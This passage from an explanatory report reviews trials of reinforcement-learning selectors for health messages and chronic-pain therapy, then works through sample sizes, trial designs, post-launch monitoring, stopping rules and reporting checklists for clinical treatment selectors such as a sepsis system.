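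The selector's group also received about 18% more messages than the random group. Each day had one slot for feedback on steps and one for encouragement, and "no message" was an option in both. The random group drew that option far more often. Choosing when to send nothing is part of what a selector is for, but a rule that always filled both slots might have worked just as well. PEARL avoided this ambiguity by sending exactly one message a day to everyone in its three message groups.

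### Trials that tested the whole package

In other trials, the groups differed in more than whether the selector made the choices. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes REINFORCE, a trial of text messages about taking medication in 60 patients with type 2 diabetes. All the patients had electronic pill bottles that recorded when they took their tablets. A reinforcement learning program chose daily texts for 29 of them, and the other 31 received no texts.

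Over six months, adherence averaged 74.3% with the texts and 67.7% without. The difference of 6.6 percentage points had a confidence interval of roughly −9 to 22, so it could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between the groups at the start, Lauffenburger and colleagues estimated a gain of 13.6 points (1.7 to 27.1). This result needs confirmation because the trial was small and the adjustment doubled the estimate. Even if the adjusted estimate is right, ordinary reminders might have produced the whole gain, because no group received unpersonalised texts for comparison.

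The trial's own records can't fill that gap. Patients took 91% of their doses on days when the text reported how well they had been doing, and about 76% on days with most other kinds of text. But the program decided who received which text, so it may have sent these reports to patients who were already taking their tablets.

AI-CBT-CP comes closer to a treatment decision, because its selector chose how patients received cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches them to change thoughts and habits that make pain harder to live with. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) describes the protocol, and the results appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2022. The trial randomised 278 patients with chronic back pain from the US veterans' health system, and all were offered ten weeks of therapy. The standard group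 had a 45-minute telephone session with a therapist each week. The other group reported their steps, sleep, pain and mood in daily automated calls, and the selector used these reports to choose each week between a 45-minute session, a 15-minute session and a recorded message from the therapist.

The main outcome was a disability score from 0 to 24, where lower is better. According to the abstract reprinted by Neuroscience News, the selector's group scored 0.72 points lower than the standard group at three months (interval from 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher) and 1.24 points lower at six months (2.48 lower to no difference). Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than full therapy. At six months, 37% of the selector's group had a meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of the standard group.

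Treatment in the selector's group took less than half as much therapist time as standard therapy, according to the abstract. Psychiatric News' *Artificial Intelligence May Help More Patients Access Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (2022) quotes the paper's figure of 30% of the time that weekly 45-minute sessions require. Both figures could be right if the 30% refers to a full course, because many patients in the standard group did not finish theirs. The University of Michigan's *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids* reports that 57% of the standard group completed all ten weeks, compared with 82% of the selector's group.

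A health service could reasonably act on this result, because it needs to know whether the cheaper package works as well. But the trial can't show that the selector chose well, because the daily calls may have kept patients engaged and shorter contacts may have been easier to fit into a working week. A third group with the same daily calls and a simple rule, such as "a full session only if pain got worse this week", would have tested what the learning added.

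### Why these results do not settle drug treatment

PEARL could pick messages at random for thousands of people because a badly chosen message does almost no harm. Zhao notes that such rapid randomisation would be unethical for a high-risk treatment. PEARL's selector also had far more results to learn from than one for sepsis would. Each person supplied a new result every day for up to 60 days, whereas a patient with sepsis may go through ten decisions and supply only one, survival or death.

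The list of options is also much easier to write for messages than for drugs. Almost all of PEARL's 155 messages were safe for almost everyone, so the system didn't need to check for allergies, kidney function or drug interactions. The messages also went to people without passing through a clinician. A drug selector that chooses well may still do no good if doctors override its best recommendations and accept its worst.

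The outcomes also differ. Steps and opened pill bottles measure behaviour, and Zhao treats whether improving such measures leads to lasting health as a separate question. AI-CBT-CP did measure disability, but its selector could correct a poor choice the following week, which may be too late for a patient who has received too much fluid.

For the same reasons, a selector's failure with messages would be weak evidence about how one would perform with drugs. Two encouraging texts may have almost the same effect, which leaves a selector little to gain, while two antibiotics can differ greatly for a particular infection. PEARL's design does carry over, though. It compares the selector with a random pick and a fixed rule, both of which choose from the selector's own list.

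### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose that 30% of patients die under usual care and the selector would lower this to 28%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the death rates in the two arms, the number of patients in each arm is

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.210 + 0.202}{0.02^2} \approx 8{,}100$$

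Halving the difference in death rates roughly quadruples the number of patients a trial needs, because the sample size formula divides by the square of that difference. A selector often makes the same choice as the clinician, and those patients can't benefit from it. If the selector differs from clinicians for a quarter of patients and lowers mortality among them by two percentage points, overall mortality falls by only half a point, from 30% to 29.5%. The trial then needs about 131,000 patients in each arm.

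#### Randomising only the disagreements

Researchers can avoid most of this by randomising only patients for whom the choices differ:

1. Clinicians write or accept the option list for the patient.
2. The treating clinician records a first choice before seeing any recommendation.
3. The selector makes its choice out of sight.
4. If the choices match, the patient receives that treatment and does not enter the comparison.
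5. If they differ, a random draw decides whether the clinician sees the selector's recommendation or carries on with the first choice.

If 30% of the patients in this group would die under the clinicians' choices, the trial again needs about 8,100 in each arm. Finding enough patients for both arms means running the selector for about 65,000 patients, compared with 262,000 in a trial that randomises everyone. The consent and equipoise conditions for random choice still apply.

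| Design | Fall in mortality to detect | Patients in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise everyone, and the average patient gains two points | 30% to 28% | 8,100 |
| Randomise everyone, but only the quarter with disagreements gain | 30% to 29.5% | 131,000 |
| Randomise only disagreements | 30% to 28% | 8,100 |
| Randomise only disagreements, and clinicians accept half of the recommendations | 30% to 29% | 32,600 |

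The last row shows why bedside use has to come before the trial. If clinicians reject half of the recommendations, and the ones they accept are no better than the rest, the benefit halves and the trial must be four times as large. Researchers who discover this after enrolment begins may have to abandon the trial. Because clinicians override some recommendations, researchers should also compare patients by their randomly assigned group, not by the treatment they received.

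This design works best for a treatment that doctors choose once, such as the first course of drugs for an *H. pylori* infection. It saves little when decisions repeat. If the selector and the clinicians have an independent 25% chance of disagreeing at each of ten decisions, 94% of patients will have at least one disagreement. Researchers can then randomise each patient once, at the first disagreement, and keep the patient in the same group for later ones. A *micro-randomised trial*, which randomises patients again at every decision, can measure a choice's effect on blood pressure an hour later, but it can't easily attribute survival to any one choice.

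Doctors may also learn from the recommendations and apply what they learn to patients in the comparison group. Randomising whole intensive care units prevents this, but patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. With 200 patients per unit and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the trial needs 1 + 199 × 0.01, or about three times, as many patients as one that randomises individuals.

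By this arithmetic, a single hospital can't test a sepsis selector's effect on survival. The AI Clinician's developers estimate in the XP1 entry that it could lower mortality by a tenth. If mortality is 30% under usual care, detecting a fall to 27% would take about 3,550 patients per arm. A trial for *H. pylori* would be much easier, because the result is known within weeks and about 1,600 patients per arm would be enough to detect a rise in the cure rate from 88% to 91%.

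### Monitoring after the trial

Even a successful trial tests only one version of the selector, with one set of lists, in the hospitals that took part. After the trial, Zhao recommends monitoring how often the system recommends each action, outcomes overall and in subgroups, uncertainty, overrides and data quality. The log of lists and choices described under safeguards contains much of this information. The hospital also needs to record each patient's outcome at a fixed time and the delay between the recommendation and the decision.

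Tracking deaths alone can be a slow way to detect harm. Suppose a unit treats 200 patients a month with an expected mortality of 30%, and raises an alarm when the monthly figure is more than two standard errors above that, or about 36.5%. If mortality rises to 33%, the chance of an alarm in a given month is about one in seven. Pooling a year's results would make the rise clear, but by then about 70 more patients than expected would have died. A sudden change in the share of patients who receive each option, or a jump in overrides, can appear within days.

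#### When to stop

The hospital should write its stopping rules before launch, before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad result. Staff should switch the selector off at once after events such as a recommendation that is not on the patient's list, a recommendation based on another patient's data, or a forbidden drug passing every check. Slower changes, such as rising overrides or worse outcomes in one group, should lead to a review by a fixed date, with the selector off for the affected patients until then. Someone on every shift needs the authority to switch it off, and clinicians need to know how to work without it.

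Comparing outcomes after the launch with those from before it can mislead, because patients and other treatments change. With ethical approval, the hospital could continue the trial on a small scale. For example, the system could withhold its recommendation in one out of ten cases where it disagrees with the clinician. These cases would provide a current comparison group and could reveal that a benefit had faded.

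#### Updating the list and the selector

Successful use also changes the data for the next version. Suppose 200 similar patients a year used to split evenly between fluids and a vasopressor. If the selector recommends the vasopressor for all of them and clinicians agree 95% of the time, only 10 a year will receive fluids. If an option needs at least 20 recent cases to be ranked, fluids would drop out, although nothing had shown them to be worse. If the selector were then retrained on these records, choices that followed its recommendations would look like independent support for it. The training data therefore have to mark which decisions followed a recommendation, and each clinician's first recorded choice becomes more useful.

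A new version should run silently beside the old one on current patients. If the two make the same choice for 99% of patients, clinicians can review the remaining 1% individually. If they differ for 20%, the new version is effectively a different treatment policy, and the old trial is weak evidence for it. The new version should then go back to limited bedside use and, if the stakes are high, to another randomised comparison. Changing the list of options can have the same effect as retraining, because the selector may choose a new option for patients who did well with the old version's choices.

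### What a report of the results should contain

Two international checklists set out what researchers should report. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early bedside studies of decision support, when researchers are still finding out how people use the system. It includes details of the users, how the system fitted into their work, how far they followed its advice, and any errors or harm. CONSORT-AI (2020) extends the standard checklist for randomised trials. It adds the system's version, how researchers obtained its data and handled poor or missing inputs, what skills its users needed, how its output contributed to decisions, and an analysis of its errors. Following either checklist makes a study easier to judge, but the study may still be badly designed.

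Neither was written for a system that selects from an expert-written list, so a report on such a system should also state who wrote the list, how often clinicians answered "none of these", how often the system disagreed with them, and how it compared with a random pick from the same options. It should also give the exact probability of a random choice, since PEARL's stated exploration setting is contradictory. Zhao also proposes that every study name the highest stage of testing its system has reached. For the AI Clinician, the highest stage with published results is still simulation.
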